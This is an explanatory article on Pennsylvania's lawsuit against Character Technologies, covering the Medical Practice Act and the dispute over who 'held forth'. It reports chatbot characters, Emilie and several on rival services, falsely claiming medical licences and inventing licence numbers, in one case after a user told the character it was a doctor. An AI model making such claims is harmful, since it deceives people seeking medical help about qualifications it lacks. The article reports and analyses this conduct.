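# Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine v. Character Technologies: the court case over chatbots that claim to be doctors

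## What is the case about, and where does it stand?

*Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine v. Character Technologies* is a civil lawsuit about a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The State Board of Medicine, which licenses Pennsylvania's doctors, filed it on 1 May 2026 against Character Technologies, Inc., the owner of the chatbot platform Character.AI. The Board accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and wants the Commonwealth Court, a statewide Pennsylvania court, to order it to stop. Searches of public sources up to 6 December 2026 found no such order and no hearing or settlement, though the docket may contain unreported filings. The company is now in Chapter 11, a form of US bankruptcy that lets a business keep running while it reorganises or sells itself. It has chosen a buyer for the platform, but the bankruptcy court must still approve the sale,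 according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

### How Character.AI works

Character.AI is a website and mobile app where people talk with invented personas, which the site calls characters. A large language model produces the replies. Such a model is trained on a huge amount of text and writes by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), which opened the case, lists books, articles, code and social media posts as typical training material.

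Users make the characters on Character.AI, and the state's lawyers treat this as the feature that distinguishes it from other chatbots. A user writes a description of the character, and the company's model generates replies to fit it. Other users can find the character through the site's search box and talk to it. The lawyers write that users can have characters "trained to have a specific personality", but they use "trained" loosely, since the user only supplies text and the model remains the company's own.

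The full public description of "Emilie", the character at the centre of the case, was "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The law firm Dechert calls Emilie user-created, and the state's lawyers do not say what else, if anything, its creator wrote. The character's replies to a state investigator included a claim to a Pennsylvania licence and an invalid licence number. So a user apparently chose the profession, and the company's model generated the sentences that the Board objects to. Much of the later legal argument depends on how a court views the contributions of the user and the company.

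*As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (2026), an investigation by the nonprofit Pennsylvania newsroom Spotlight PA that appeared in Insurance Journal, includes a rival company's explanation of why a model would make up a licence number. The company, Kindroid, said that when a user asks a character set up as a physician for its number, the model produces something plausible for the role, as it would with a made-up case citation or patient history. It cannot look anything up in the medical board's registry. Kindroid has an obvious interest in making the behaviour sound innocent, but its explanation fits what the reporters saw.

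A reporter ran much the same test as the state's investigator, picking a ready-made character or writing a description to create a doctor, then listing hypothetical symptoms and asking for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when asked. "Dr. Jenna", a Talkie character with more than 1,300 followers, gave "12345". The Replika character at first declined to give advice and recommended a healthcare provider, and it gave a number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. ChatGPT, Claude and Google Gemini did not claim to hold a medical licence under the same circumstances.

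These few conversations are not enough to estimate how often chatbots invent credentials, but they suggest that Character.AI is not unusual among role-playing sites. They also suggest that not every language model will invent credentials when asked to play a doctor, since three of the best-known ones did not.

According to the petition, Character.AI has over twenty million monthly active users worldwide and over eighteen million characters. The user count comes from the company's blog, and the character count, which is probably less reliable, comes from a website that compiles statistics. The basic service is free, and the investigator used a free account. A Character.AI+ subscription costs $9.99 a month and gives users priority access, shorter delays and a way to skip the waiting rooms.

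The total numbers of characters and users don't measure the problem the Board is complaining about. Most of the eighteen million characters presumably have nothing to do with medicine, and the state's lawyers don't count those that do. They report only that the investigator's search for "psychiatry" brought up "a large number". They also don't estimate how many users live in Pennsylvania. The closest figure is a national one that a group of state attorneys general later gave the bankruptcy court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a blog's summary of their filing, the company's records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, of which more than 2.1 million had a declared age under 18.

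### Who is suing whom

The Board is part of Pennsylvania's Department of State, which handles matters such as professional licensing. It regulates medicine in the state through "licensure, registration, certification and discipline", according to its *Interstate Medical Licensure Compact*, and oversees physician assistants and naturopathic doctors as well as physicians and surgeons. Its thirteen members include seven medical doctors, one physician assistant and two representatives of the general public, according to the statute reproduced on FindLaw. They also include the state's health secretary and its licensing commissioner, or people they designate.

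The only defendant is Character Technologies, a Delaware corporation with its main office in Redwood City, California. The Board has not sued Emilie's creator or the company's founders.

Attorneys general are the more familiar plaintiffs in cases of this kind. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies and its founders in January 2026, alleging, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), that the company preys on children and leads them to self-harm. A licensing board brought Pennsylvania's case, most likely because the case rests on the Medical Practice Act (63 P.S. §§ 422.1 to 422.53). The Act allows only people with a licence to practise medicine, and it covers presenting oneself as authorised to practise as well as treating anyone. Section 422.38 allows the Board, or the commissioner in charge of the state's licensing bureau, to ask a court to stop unlicensed practice. Pennsylvanians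 elect their attorney general separately from their governor, so this route also let the governor's administration bring the case with its own lawyers. Three attorneys from the Department of State appear on the petition.

The Board's choice makes the lawsuit narrow, with a single count under a single statute, and the Board does not have to show that anyone was harmed. The company's other legal troubles have mostly concerned children. Levy (2026), in the Associated Press report *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI*, mentions a January settlement with a Florida mother who alleged that a chatbot had pushed her teenage son to kill himself, and a ban on minors using the chatbots that the company had introduced the previous autumn. Such a ban would not resolve the Board's complaint, which applies equally when a character claims to an adult that it has a medical licence. Levy reports that the company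 responded publicly that it tells users in disclaimers that characters are not real people, that what they say is fiction and that nobody should rely on them for professional advice.

The investigation behind the suit began with a task force at the Department of State. Governor Josh Shapiro announced it on 27 February 2026, the date on PAcast's *Governor Shapiro Takes Action to Protect Pennsylvanians Using AI* (2026), along with a way for the public to report chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. The Shapiro Administration says the twelve-member task force is looking into whether companion chatbots are engaging in unlicensed practice and whether licence holders are misusing them. The Character.AI suit was the first to result from this work. White (2026) reported in *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* that officials hinted there could be more.

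In June 2025, a coalition under the Consumer Federation of America (2026) had already sent a complaint about therapy chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio to the Federal Trade Commission and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all fifty states and the District of Columbia. It is unclear whether the complaint influenced Pennsylvania.

### Why the case is in the Commonwealth Court

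An ordinary civil suit in Pennsylvania starts in a county court, called a court of common pleas. The Commonwealth Court is mainly an appeals court, one of two at the middle level of the state's system, and specialises in cases that involve government. Its nine judges also conduct trials in suits brought by or against the state (Spotlight PA, 2023).

The Board relies on 42 Pa.C.S. § 761(a)(2). In the text that FindLaw publishes, that provision gives the court "original jurisdiction" over civil actions by the state government, which means it can hear them first and not only on appeal. The only exception is eminent domain, the compulsory taking of property. Subsection (b) gives the county courts the same power when the state is the party suing, so the Board could have filed in one of them. It filed instead in a court with statewide authority, one step below the Pennsylvania Supreme Court.

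The petition's full title is "petition for review in the nature of a complaint in equity", which is the form a party uses to start a new case in the Commonwealth Court. The title makes it sound like an appeal, but there was no earlier decision to appeal. "Equity" is the traditional name for the branch of law in which courts give orders about conduct instead of awarding damages.

### An order, and no money

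The Board wants an injunction, which is a court order to do something or, more commonly, to stop doing it. Anyone who disobeys the order risks punishment for contempt of court. A preliminary injunction temporarily stops the conduct while the court decides who is right. A permanent injunction is issued after the court has found that the conduct was unlawful.

The case has been open for seven months, and without a preliminary injunction the company is under no order from this court while it waits for a decision. When the Shapiro Administration announced the suit, it said it was seeking such an injunction, but the petition does not separately request a temporary order. It closes by asking the court to order the company to "cease and desist from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery".

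The Board does not ask for damages, a fine or refunds to subscribers. The petition's first page mentions a possible judgment for "any money claimed", but that is the standard notice to defendants in Pennsylvania. If the Board wins, nobody who confided in Emilie will receive any money, and the direct cost to the company will be the cost of complying. Section 422.38 leaves room for other civil or criminal proceedings over the same conduct, so the lack of a money claim here would not by itself rule one out elsewhere.

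### Timeline

The bankruptcy dates below come from the company's notices, the auction announcement and *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), except for the date of the attorneys general's filing, which comes from Bot Mutiny.

- 27 February 2026: Governor Shapiro announces the Department of State's AI task force.
- March 2026: Shapiro and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, hold a roundtable on protecting the public from harmful uses of AI.
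- 1 May 2026: The Board files its petition in the Commonwealth Court, which gives the case the number 220 MD 2026.
- 5 May 2026: The governor's office makes the suit public. The company declines to discuss it and points to its disclaimers.
- 12 October 2026: The company files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, case number 26-11603.
- 14 October 2026: A group of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, tells the bankruptcy court that any sale must deal with safety and privacy. Their filing mentions the Board's case.
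- 4 November 2026: The bankruptcy court approves the rules for bidding on the company's assets.
- 2 December 2026: The company names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform.
- 7 and 8 December 2026: Dates that the bankruptcy court has set for its hearing on the sale. The company expects to complete the deal around 31 December if the court approves.

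## What did the state's investigator find?

The Board's factual case rests on one conversation between a state investigator and Emilie. The state's lawyers describe it in thirteen short paragraphs of the petition, quoting some of the character's replies and paraphrasing others.

### The conversation with Emilie

The investigator, from the Department of State's Bureau of Enforcement and Investigation, opened a free account while in Harrisburg, the state capital, using his government email address. He then created a character of his own, through which he could talk to the others. The Pennsylvania Department of State's petition does not describe this character, so it is unclear whether he appeared on the site as an ordinary patient or as somebody more obviously made up. The company responded to the suit by saying that characters are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying",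 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An AI chatbot said it was licensed to practice psychiatry in Pennsylvania* (2026). The investigator's character could therefore matter later, because a claim to be a doctor looks less serious if the patient is plainly fictional too.

He searched for "psychiatry" and chose Emilie from the results. He told the character that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired all the time and unmotivated. It mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could do the assessment itself, to see if medication might help him. "Well technically, I could," it replied. "It's within my remit as a Doctor."

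The character also claimed to have gone to medical school at Imperial College London, to have practised for seven years, and to have full registration as a psychiatrist with the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK. When the investigator asked whether it had a licence in Pennsylvania, his home state, it replied, "I actually am licensed in PA", and said it had done "a stint in Philadelphia". It then gave its licence number as PS306189.

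According to the petition, that number is not a valid licence number for practising medicine and surgery in Pennsylvania. The petition doesn't rule out that it belongs to someone in another licensed profession, though this probably makes little difference to the Board's claim.

Some public accounts of the conversation go further than the petition. Governor Shapiro told CNN that the chatbot was "dispensing medical advice" within a few minutes and that the information was "really dangerous", according to the transcript in the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Sues Character.AI in First-of-Its-Kind Crackdown on AI Chatbots*. Smith (2026) reported in *Lehigh professor calls Pennsylvania's Character.AI lawsuit a 'practical' first step* that Emilie said it could prescribe medication. In the petition, the reply about the assessment comes closest to such a claim but does not quite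 make it. The petition describes no prescription or course of treatment.

The evidence that Emilie claimed false credentials is much stronger than the evidence that it gave bad advice. The state's lawyers do not allege that anything it said about depression was medically wrong. A real psychiatrist might well have raised depression with someone who felt sad, empty and tired, and suggested an assessment.

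### How the task force came to the case

The state had found chatbots like this before the task force existed. In early February, Shapiro told legislators in *Governor Shapiro's 2026-27 Budget Address as Prepared for Delivery* that "we've even discovered bots" claiming to hold Pennsylvania medical licences. He said he would argue that this was illegal. He had directed the Departments of State and Health, the state police and his Office of General Counsel to explore every legal option for holding the developers accountable. He did not name the apps.

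The Department of State then set up the task force and its complaint system. All the members are department employees, but the department has not published their names and did not answer when White asked how it chose them. The attorney general can investigate the same companies under the state's consumer protection law, and the two offices agreed to share complaints and refer cases to each other, according to PAcast.

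The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Report Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot* invites people to report "any negative experience" with a chatbot providing unlicensed health care, including one they think someone else is having. It also states that no AI chatbot holds a licence for any health profession in the state. White reported that the department had received 18 complaints by early May. That is not many for a state of about 13 million people, but the complaint system was little more than two months old, and people who believe a chatbot's claims have no reason to report it.

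It is unclear what led the task force to Character.AI in particular. A department spokesperson told White that the source of the complaint was "confidential", which suggests that somebody complained. Shapiro said on CNN that his administration had "challenged" the department to use the technology and see what risks it posed. Both may be true, since investigators could have received a complaint about a site they already had instructions to try.

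How the investigation began affects what evidence the Board may have. If a member of the public complained about their own experience with a character, the Board may have a witness it has not mentioned. The investigator's conversation could be most of its evidence if the department started the investigation on its own. When the Shapiro Administration announced the suit, it said the investigation had found characters claiming to be licensed medical professionals, including psychiatrists. The petition contains only a general sentence to that effect and describes only one character, Emilie.

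### How strong is the evidence?

One conversation can show that the company's model generated these sentences once, but not how often that happens. Chatbots normally pick their words with some randomness, so the same character might answer the same question differently on another day. The petition mentions no repeat of the test and gives no date for the conversation. The department's published copy also has no transcript attached, so it is hard to tell what came between the quoted replies. For instance, the petition does not mention the disclaimers that the company says appear in every chat.

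A little evidence also comes from outside the state's investigation. Smith, an editor at the local news site Lehigh Daily, tried Character.AI on 5 May, the day the suit became public. A user-created character called "Medical professional" claimed to be a "trained, licensed mental health professional". Smith does not report that it named a state or gave a licence number, so this is a weaker example than Emilie, but it involved a different character and a different tester.

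A possibly more serious example comes from WNEP, a television station in northeastern Pennsylvania. According to a WNEP headline in the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's list of news coverage, "the bot" gave the station an actual doctor's licence number. The headline is thin evidence and does not identify the character. If the headline is accurate, following the usual advice to check a doctor's number with the state would have made things worse, because the user would have found a real doctor with a valid licence.

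A sceptic could object that the investigator tried to elicit the most damaging statements. He asked about Pennsylvania, and the character might never have mentioned the state otherwise. A model that plays roles tends to go along with what the user seems to want, so asking a question like this makes a yes more likely. The petition does not make clear whether he also asked for a licence number.

But "no" would have been truthful, and it would have suited the role just as well, since most psychiatrists who trained in London have never held a Pennsylvania licence. Real patients also ask doctors about their credentials. And the character had called itself a doctor before Pennsylvania came up.

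Shapiro stressed on CNN that the investigators used official email addresses and "were not masking who they were". That weakens any suggestion that the state tricked the company, but the model presumably never received the address. In the chat itself, the investigator was, as The Philadelphia Inquirer put it, "roleplaying" someone with those symptoms.

The state's lawyers cite about 45,500 user interactions with Emilie by 17 April 2026 but do not define an interaction. If it means a single message, and a typical conversation has twenty messages, the total would be fewer than 2,300 conversations. One person could account for hundreds of messages, and the count is not limited to Pennsylvania. It also doesn't distinguish people who believed Emilie was a psychiatrist from people who were enjoying a story about one.

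The petition names no user who believed the character or came to harm, and the statute does not require one. Research on AI medical answers gives some reason to think a user could believe it. The Altoona Mirror's *State targets AI misinformation* (2026) describes a study in which 300 people read answers to medical questions, some by doctors and some by chatbots. Participants trusted even low-accuracy AI answers and were inclined to follow potentially harmful advice in them. But they were judging written answers, and someone who has picked a character from a role-playing site may be more sceptical.

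The Board's account is more solid than a bare allegation because William King, a professional conduct investigator at the department, signed a statement verifying that the petition's facts are true to the best of his "knowledge, information, and belief". He did not swear an oath, but he signed subject to the criminal penalties for false statements to authorities. The petition does not name the investigator who talked to Emilie, but it was probably King, who has the same job title. If not, he was verifying a colleague's work. The company presumably also has its own record of the chat, so a long dispute over the wording seems unlikely.

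The other is Emilie's public description, which called the character a doctor of psychiatry before the investigator had typed anything, so no leading question prompted the claim. The description could also hurt the Board's case, because "You are her patient" reads rather like a stage direction, and the company can cite it as a sign that users knew they were entering a scene.

### Spotlight PA's test of other services

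A month after the suit became public, characters on five rival services gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers in a test by Spotlight PA. Spotlight PA found ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots by reading online articles and message boards (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*).

Some of the characters first said they had too little information for a diagnosis and asked for more. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna" suggested the symptoms could come from depression, asked about family history and claimed to have been in practice for five years. The Replika character gave its false number and said, "Let's focus on getting you feeling better, shall we?"

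Five in ten is not a reliable failure rate, because White does not name the other five services or describe what their characters said, and ten popular chatbots found through articles and message boards are not a random sample of the industry. The test also mixed characters that users create with characters that already exist. Replika and Nomi require users to create their own, so the reporter who received the false number had also created the doctor, and anyone who has done that is unlikely to be fooled. Dr. Jenna already existed on Talkie and had an audience, which makes it the closest match to Emilie among the examples White describes in detail.

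Chatbots at Meta, a much larger company, have also invented credentials. A 404 Media reporter spent weeks talking to therapist characters on Meta's AI Studio, some made by the reporter and some by other users. When pressed, most listed invented licence numbers and degrees, and some claimed to have private practices. One gave its licence number as LP94372 and offered to walk the reporter through checking it with a licensing board.

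White reports no test of Character.AI itself, so the results cannot confirm what Emilie told the investigator, show how often the company's characters claim a licence, or establish whether Character.AI is better or worse than its rivals. The results don't excuse the company, because the Board can enforce the Act against one business while others do the same thing. Replika told White that it had "taken measures" to address "valid concerns" in the Pennsylvania suit, but did not explain what the measures were.

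## Does a chatbot that says it is a doctor break Pennsylvania's medical licensing law?

Emilie's replies to the investigator fit the Medical Practice Act's ban on false claims to be a doctor quite closely. Whether the company made those claims is less clear, because the Act dates from 1985 and is worded for humans who speak for themselves. Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen think this is the first time a state medical board has gone to court under a medical practice act over an AI chatbot (*The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, Petrie-Flom Center). Both sides will therefore have to argue from the Act's text and from decisions, some a century old, about human defendants.

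### What the Act forbids

Section 422.10 lists four things that nobody except a medical doctor may do. In the text that appears in FindLaw's *Unauthorized practice of medicine and surgery*, they are:

1. to practise medicine and surgery;
2. to "purport to practice" it, which means claiming to;
3. to "hold forth as authorized to practice" it by using a title, such as medical doctor or physician;
4. to "otherwise hold forth as authorized to practice" it.

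Only the first of the four clauses requires someone to have practiced medicine. The Act defines medicine and surgery as the art and science that aims at "the cure of diseases and the preservation of the health of man", except for healing by prayer or other spiritual means. It defines the healing arts as diagnosis and treatment "in any manner whatsoever" of a disease or ailment, according to FindLaw. To win on the first clause, the Board would have to persuade the court that mentioning depression and discussing an assessment amount to diagnosis or treatment. The other three clauses require only a claim, so the Board need not prove that Emilie treated anyone.

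A different section, *63 Pa. Stat. § 422.38* (1985), lets the Board go to court. The section makes it unlawful to "practice, or attempt to offer to practice, medicine and surgery" without a licence, and allows courts to stop unlawful practice when the Board asks. The Board does not have to show that "any person is individually injured".

Licensing law is meant to keep unqualified people away from patients before any harm occurs, whereas a patient who sues over bad treatment has to prove harm. In *Commonwealth v. Seibert*, Justice Stewart (1918) explained that the purpose of an earlier Pennsylvania licensing law was to give only people who had passed the state's examination "the right to invite public confidence" as medical doctors. If that is still the purpose, a false claim to a licence is a wrong in itself, even if the advice that follows is sensible.

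### Which clauses fit Emilie?

| Conduct under § 422.10 | Closest facts in the petition | Source of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Practising | Emilie mentioned depression and asked about booking an assessment | The model |
| Purporting to practise | Emilie claimed seven years in practice and called an assessment "within my remit" | The model |
| Holding forth by title | "Doctor of psychiatry" in the description, "as a Doctor" in the chat | A user, then the model |
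| Otherwise holding forth | Emilie claimed a Pennsylvania licence and gave a number | The model |

The fourth clause gives the Board its strongest argument. Claiming a Pennsylvania licence and reciting its number seems about as clear a way as any to present oneself as authorised to practise medicine in the state. Cooley's lawyers say the bar for proving unauthorised practice appears low, and think each of Emilie's claims could count as evidence, alone or together with the others.

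The title clause is a little harder to apply. The Act does not list "Psychiatrist" among its titles, but the list is open-ended and a psychiatrist is a kind of physician, so this should not be much of an obstacle for a court. The state's lawyers allege the use of the title "Psychiatrist" but do not quote Emilie using that word. Their nearest quotation is "Doctor of psychiatry", from the public description that a user apparently wrote. The company's argument that users are responsible for characters is therefore strongest for the title and weakest for the licence number, which no user is known to have supplied.

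The closest Pennsylvania precedent for Emilie's answers is probably *Commonwealth v. Allison* (1931). Harvey Allison had a licence to treat people with herbs and massage. When a patient's mother asked what kind of doctor he was, he answered, "I am a medical doctor like all other doctors", and said he had been practising for thirty-five years. The state's Superior Court upheld his conviction in an opinion by Judge Gawthrop. Allison, like Emilie, made the claim privately in answer to a direct question, so his case weakens the objection that the investigator drew out Emilie's claim by asking.

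But Allison had also examined the patient, sold her medicine and signed her death certificate. Seibert, the defendant in the 1918 case, treated people for a fee by manipulating their bodies. In *Commonwealth v. Read* (1921), Judge Orlady wrote that "Doctor Read", a Philadelphia seller of patent medicines whose adverts boasted of 32,000 cures, felt his customers' pulses and prescribed his own remedies. None of these cases involved someone who claimed to be a doctor but treated nobody.

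### Can a court stop a claim as well as a practice?

Section 422.10 bars holding forth, but section 422.38, which contains the power to issue an injunction, does not use the words "hold forth". It covers practising and attempting to offer to practise. The company could therefore concede that Emilie made a false claim and still argue that the injunction the Board seeks is not available for such claims.

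The Pennsylvania Department of State's lawyers avoid this problem by treating § 422.10 as the Act's definition of unauthorised practice. The section is a list of prohibitions and does not read much like a definition, but its heading, "Unauthorized practice of medicine and surgery", gives their interpretation some support.

The old cases help them more. Stewart treated practising and holding out as nearly the same thing. He wrote that Seibert had practised medicine, "that is, he held himself out to the public" as skilled in healing. Three years later, Orlady wrote that a person who holds himself out as competent to prescribe "is engaged in the practice of medicine". But both judges were applying a 1911 statute that put practising and holding forth in a single sentence.

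A more recent decision under the present Act is less favourable to the Board. In 2007 the Board fined Diane Goslin, a lay midwife, $10,000 for practising medicine without a licence and $1,000 for practising midwifery without one. It considered separately whether she had practised medicine and whether she had held herself out as authorised to do so, and found that she had practised it but had not held herself out. The Commonwealth Court reversed the whole order in *D. Goslin v. State Board of Medicine* (2008). Judge Friedman explained that the Act allows licensed nurse-midwives to practise midwifery, so midwifery cannot be the same thing as medicine and surgery.

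In a footnote, Friedman noted that the Act's civil penalty section does not allow the Board to penalise someone for holding herself out as a nurse-midwife. She added that § 422.38 does make it unlawful to attempt to offer to practise as one without a licence. The footnote did not decide the case, and it concerned a different profession. Still, it suggests that the court might not treat every false claim as practice, and that it reads § 422.38 as covering more than practice.

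The Board may therefore be safest relying on the phrase "attempt to offer to practice". Emilie's reply about doing the assessment, "Well technically, I could", is a weak offer, but it is closer to an offer than a licence number is. The state's lawyers quote the phrase in the petition but don't argue that this exchange meets it. They focus on the title and the licence, which make a stronger impression but leave the mismatch between the two sections unresolved.

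### Is the company a "person"?

Both sections almost certainly apply to corporations. They apply to a "person", which the Act's list of definitions does not include, so the word takes its meaning from Pennsylvania's general definitions at 1 Pa.C.S. § 1991. In the version on Counsel Stack, "person" includes a corporation and "individual" means a natural person, unless the context clearly indicates otherwise.

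The company would have to argue from context that the law does not cover corporations. The Act defines a medical doctor as an individual, and § 422.38 directs the court to stop "him" from practising until "he" has a licence, which a corporation could never get. This wording is fair evidence that legislators in 1985 were picturing people, but reading the law this way would have strange results, because a business could then advertise itself as a doctor and the Board could sue only its staff.

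The Act's criminal penalties, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Penalties*, cover "the responsible officer or employee of any corporation" who breaks it. That suggests the legislature expected companies to be involved in violations. The company could reply that legislators would not have needed to mention corporate officers if "person" already covered corporations. But they more likely mentioned officers because the section provides for imprisonment, and a corporation can't be imprisoned.

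Pennsylvania courts have also dealt with a corporation that held itself out as a professional. In *Neill v. Gimbel Bros., Inc* (1938), a group of optometrists sued Gimbel Brothers, which ran a department store in Philadelphia. The trial judge ordered the store to stop practising optometry and holding itself out as an optometrist. The optometrists appealed because they also wanted the order to stop the store from employing licensed optometrists.

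Pennsylvania's Supreme Court agreed that a corporation may not provide optometry through employees, according to *The Corporate Practice of Medicine* by the law firm Lamb McErlane. The court reasoned that a corporation "cannot possess the personal qualities required of a practitioner". So a company's inability to qualify for a licence was a reason to keep it out of the profession and gave it no immunity.

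*Neill* concerned optometry, which has its own statute. The optometry regulations in the Pennsylvania Code now expressly allow an unlicensed corporation to be cited for unlicensed practice. Section 422.10 has no such provision, but one is hardly necessary because the general definition of "person" includes corporations.

### Who held forth?

The case looks hardest on this point because the Act covers a person who "holds forth" as a doctor, but doesn't specify how it applies when a user writes the chatbot's description, a model generates the replies and a company runs the site.

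The state's lawyers describe the company's part in two ways. They first write that it breaks the law "by allowing an AI system character to engage in conversations" while the character holds itself out as a doctor. Later they write that the company itself engaged in unauthorised practice "through the use of" its AI system. The first description is weaker, because neither section bans allowing someone else to hold forth as a doctor. If the speaker was the user or the character, the Board would have to show that the company had a duty to prevent such claims, and these sections don't contain one.

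The second description treats the model as the company's instrument. Seibert had a sign outside his office with "Dr." on it, and no judge had to ask whether the sign itself was practising medicine. On this view, Emilie is a more elaborate sign that the company owns and uses to communicate with the public on its website, and the company is answerable for its words.

Character Technologies can reasonably reply that its case differs from Seibert's. Seibert chose the words on his sign, and they described him. Nobody at the company chose "PS306189", and probably nobody there knew about it until the state did. Emilie's claim to be a doctor was also about Emilie, a fictional character, rather than about the company. On this argument, a company that supplies tools for making up characters looks more like a publisher of interactive fiction than like Seibert.

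The user who created the character seems to have played a smaller part in the chat than in the description. That user was not in the conversation when the investigator asked about Pennsylvania. Unless the user had written further instructions that the petition does not mention, the model produced the claims about the licence, its number and the stint in Philadelphia without the user's help. *Character flaw* (2026), by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, suggests that the company may not have written the problematic claims directly but enabled them through the platform's design. That is fair for "Doctor of psychiatry", but it probably understates the company's role in the licence number, which came from the company's own model.

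If the user did not supply the number and software cannot be a defendant, then either the company held forth or nobody did. A judge may find it hard to accept that nobody did after 45,500 interactions with a chatbot that called itself a psychiatrist, but that answer is possible. The company can argue that the statute has a gap and that the legislature should fill it.

Two details of the wording slightly favour the Board. The 1911 law barred a person from holding "himself or herself forth" as a practitioner. The present Act says only "hold forth as authorized to practice", which more easily covers someone who presents a character, rather than himself, as authorised, though the drafters may only have meant to simplify the wording. Also, neither § 422.10 nor § 422.38 mentions knowledge or intent, so it may not matter that the company didn't know what Emilie was telling people when the Board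 is asking only for an order to stop.

A New York bill, SB 7263, would put responsibility on a chatbot's "proprietor", as Yolin explains in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (2026). A proprietor is any entity that owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the technology to others. Character Technologies would plainly be a proprietor. Pennsylvania's Act doesn't use that term. Whether the chatbot's claims were the company's own will matter again if the company raises Section 230 as a defense.

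### Can software practise medicine?

The Board does not need to show that the chatbot practiced medicine, because the defendant is the company and holding forth does not require practice. Whether the chatbot practiced medicine would matter if the court rejected the holding-forth theory and the Board had to rely on the first clause of § 422.10.

The definition of the healing arts is arguably broad enough to cover a chatbot, since diagnosis "in any manner whatsoever" does not obviously require a physical examination. The company could answer that only a person can have "science and skill", and that a model which predicts likely words has neither. But even if the software was not practising medicine, a company that used it as an instrument to diagnose people could be.

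The court's judges disagreed in *Goslin v. State Board of Medicine* about how far the practising clause extends. Judge Smith-Ribner, dissenting, considered that Goslin practised medicine through acts such as taking pap tests and deciding which pregnancies looked normal and when there was an emergency, even though she had never held herself out as a physician. A court that followed this approach might well conclude that a chatbot was practising medicine when it sorted users' symptoms into mild and serious. The majority's opinion is binding, but it relied on the special place of midwifery in the Act and would not settle a case about depression.

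President Judge Leadbetter joined that dissent. Fourteen years later she wrote the majority opinion in *Maria McElwee v. Bureau of Professional and Occupational Affairs* (2022), on the "novel" question of whether animal chiropractic is veterinary medicine. The court upheld the finding that McElwee had practised without a licence, according to the state veterinary association's newsletter, PVMA's *"Scope of Practice" Alert* (2022). So the Commonwealth Court will sometimes apply a licensing law to an activity it has not considered before. However, McElwee was a person who worked on animals, and her case involved neither software nor a claim made by a third party.

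The line between conversation and medical practice is perhaps hardest to draw in mental health. Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen point out that conversation in this field is used for both assessment and treatment, so a chatbot can move from sympathy to something like therapy without any obvious change. The signs of a medical visit, such as an appointment or a fee, are usually missing, though Emilie imitated one by suggesting that the investigator book an assessment.

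### Do the disclaimers undo the claim?

The company has publicly responded to the suit by saying that its disclaimers mark everything a character says as fiction. Neither § 422.10 nor § 422.38 deals with disclaimers, so the effect of the company's disclaimers depends on what "hold forth" means.

If the law protects public confidence, as Stewart wrote, the company can argue that its chatbots no longer invite that confidence once users have seen its notices. A reader who knows that every line is invented has no more reason to trust the chatbot's licence number than its supposed stint in Philadelphia. The stage direction in Emilie's description supports this argument.

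*Goslin* offers the company a little support. The parties in that case agreed that Goslin told people she was not a nurse-midwife licensed by the state, and the Board found that she had not held herself out as authorised to practise medicine. But her disclaimer was consistent with the other things she told people about herself, whereas Character.AI's notice contradicts Emilie's replies.

The Board's best argument is that Emilie's claim contradicted the notice. The notice is a general one that appears in every chat, while Emilie made a specific claim in answer to a direct question. A licence number also has little use except to make such a claim checkable, and so more believable. It would be odd if an unlicensed person could tell each visitor that he was licensed and be safe from the Board because he had put up a sign marked "for entertainment only".

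In its warning, the company tells users not to rely on characters for professional advice but does not address whether a character has a licence. The Board would find it much harder to argue its case if, whenever a character claimed to have a medical licence, the site showed a notice that none of its characters has one.

Law firms have mostly sided with the Board on this point. McDermott's lawyers warn that disclaimers are not a "safe harbor", and Cooley's add that they may even be used to show that a company knew the law. But McDermott's main evidence is that Pennsylvania sued despite the notices, and a court may not share the state's view. Cooley cites a 1992 case about surgeons' gloves and federal device law. Amir and his co-authors leave the question open, which seems right. The notices probably help the company more with the chatbot's use of a doctor's title, which looks like part of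 a story, than with its claim to hold a licence.

### Where the theory stops

An actor who plays a doctor uses the title and may show a licence, but he is not holding forth as a doctor, because nobody in the audience thinks he is offering to treat them. If he met a depressed man in the lobby after the show and told him that he was licensed in Pennsylvania and could assess him, being an actor would be a weak defence.

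Emilie falls somewhere between an actor playing a doctor and a person falsely claiming to be one. The company will presumably argue that the whole conversation was fiction. The Board can reply that a user who describes his own symptoms and asks about medication may have stopped role-playing, and that the chatbot kept claiming to be a doctor either way. The investigator was himself pretending, so his conversation is a weaker test of this point than a real patient's would be.

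Read literally, the phrase "otherwise hold forth as authorized to practice" might cover a man who falsely tells a stranger at a party that he has a medical licence. The Board seems very unlikely to sue him, and the old decisions give a reason to exclude him, because they emphasize signs, adverts and public confidence. Emilie is much more like a sign, because anyone who searched the site for "psychiatry" could find the character and read its description.

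A general chatbot that explains the symptoms of depression and claims no credentials falls outside the last three clauses. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini claimed no medical licence in Spotlight PA's test, so a victory for the Board on holding forth would not cover their conduct in that test. The Board could act against such services only by proving that they practise medicine, which would be difficult.

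In their Petrie-Flom Center essay, Amir and his colleagues see this as a serious weakness of the approach. They expect companies to stop their chatbots from blatantly claiming to hold a licence, and the approach would then miss the many conversations in which a chatbot provides something like care without making that claim. They are probably right about the large companies but may be too optimistic about the rest, since characters on five smaller services were still giving out made-up Pennsylvania licence numbers a month after the suit became public.

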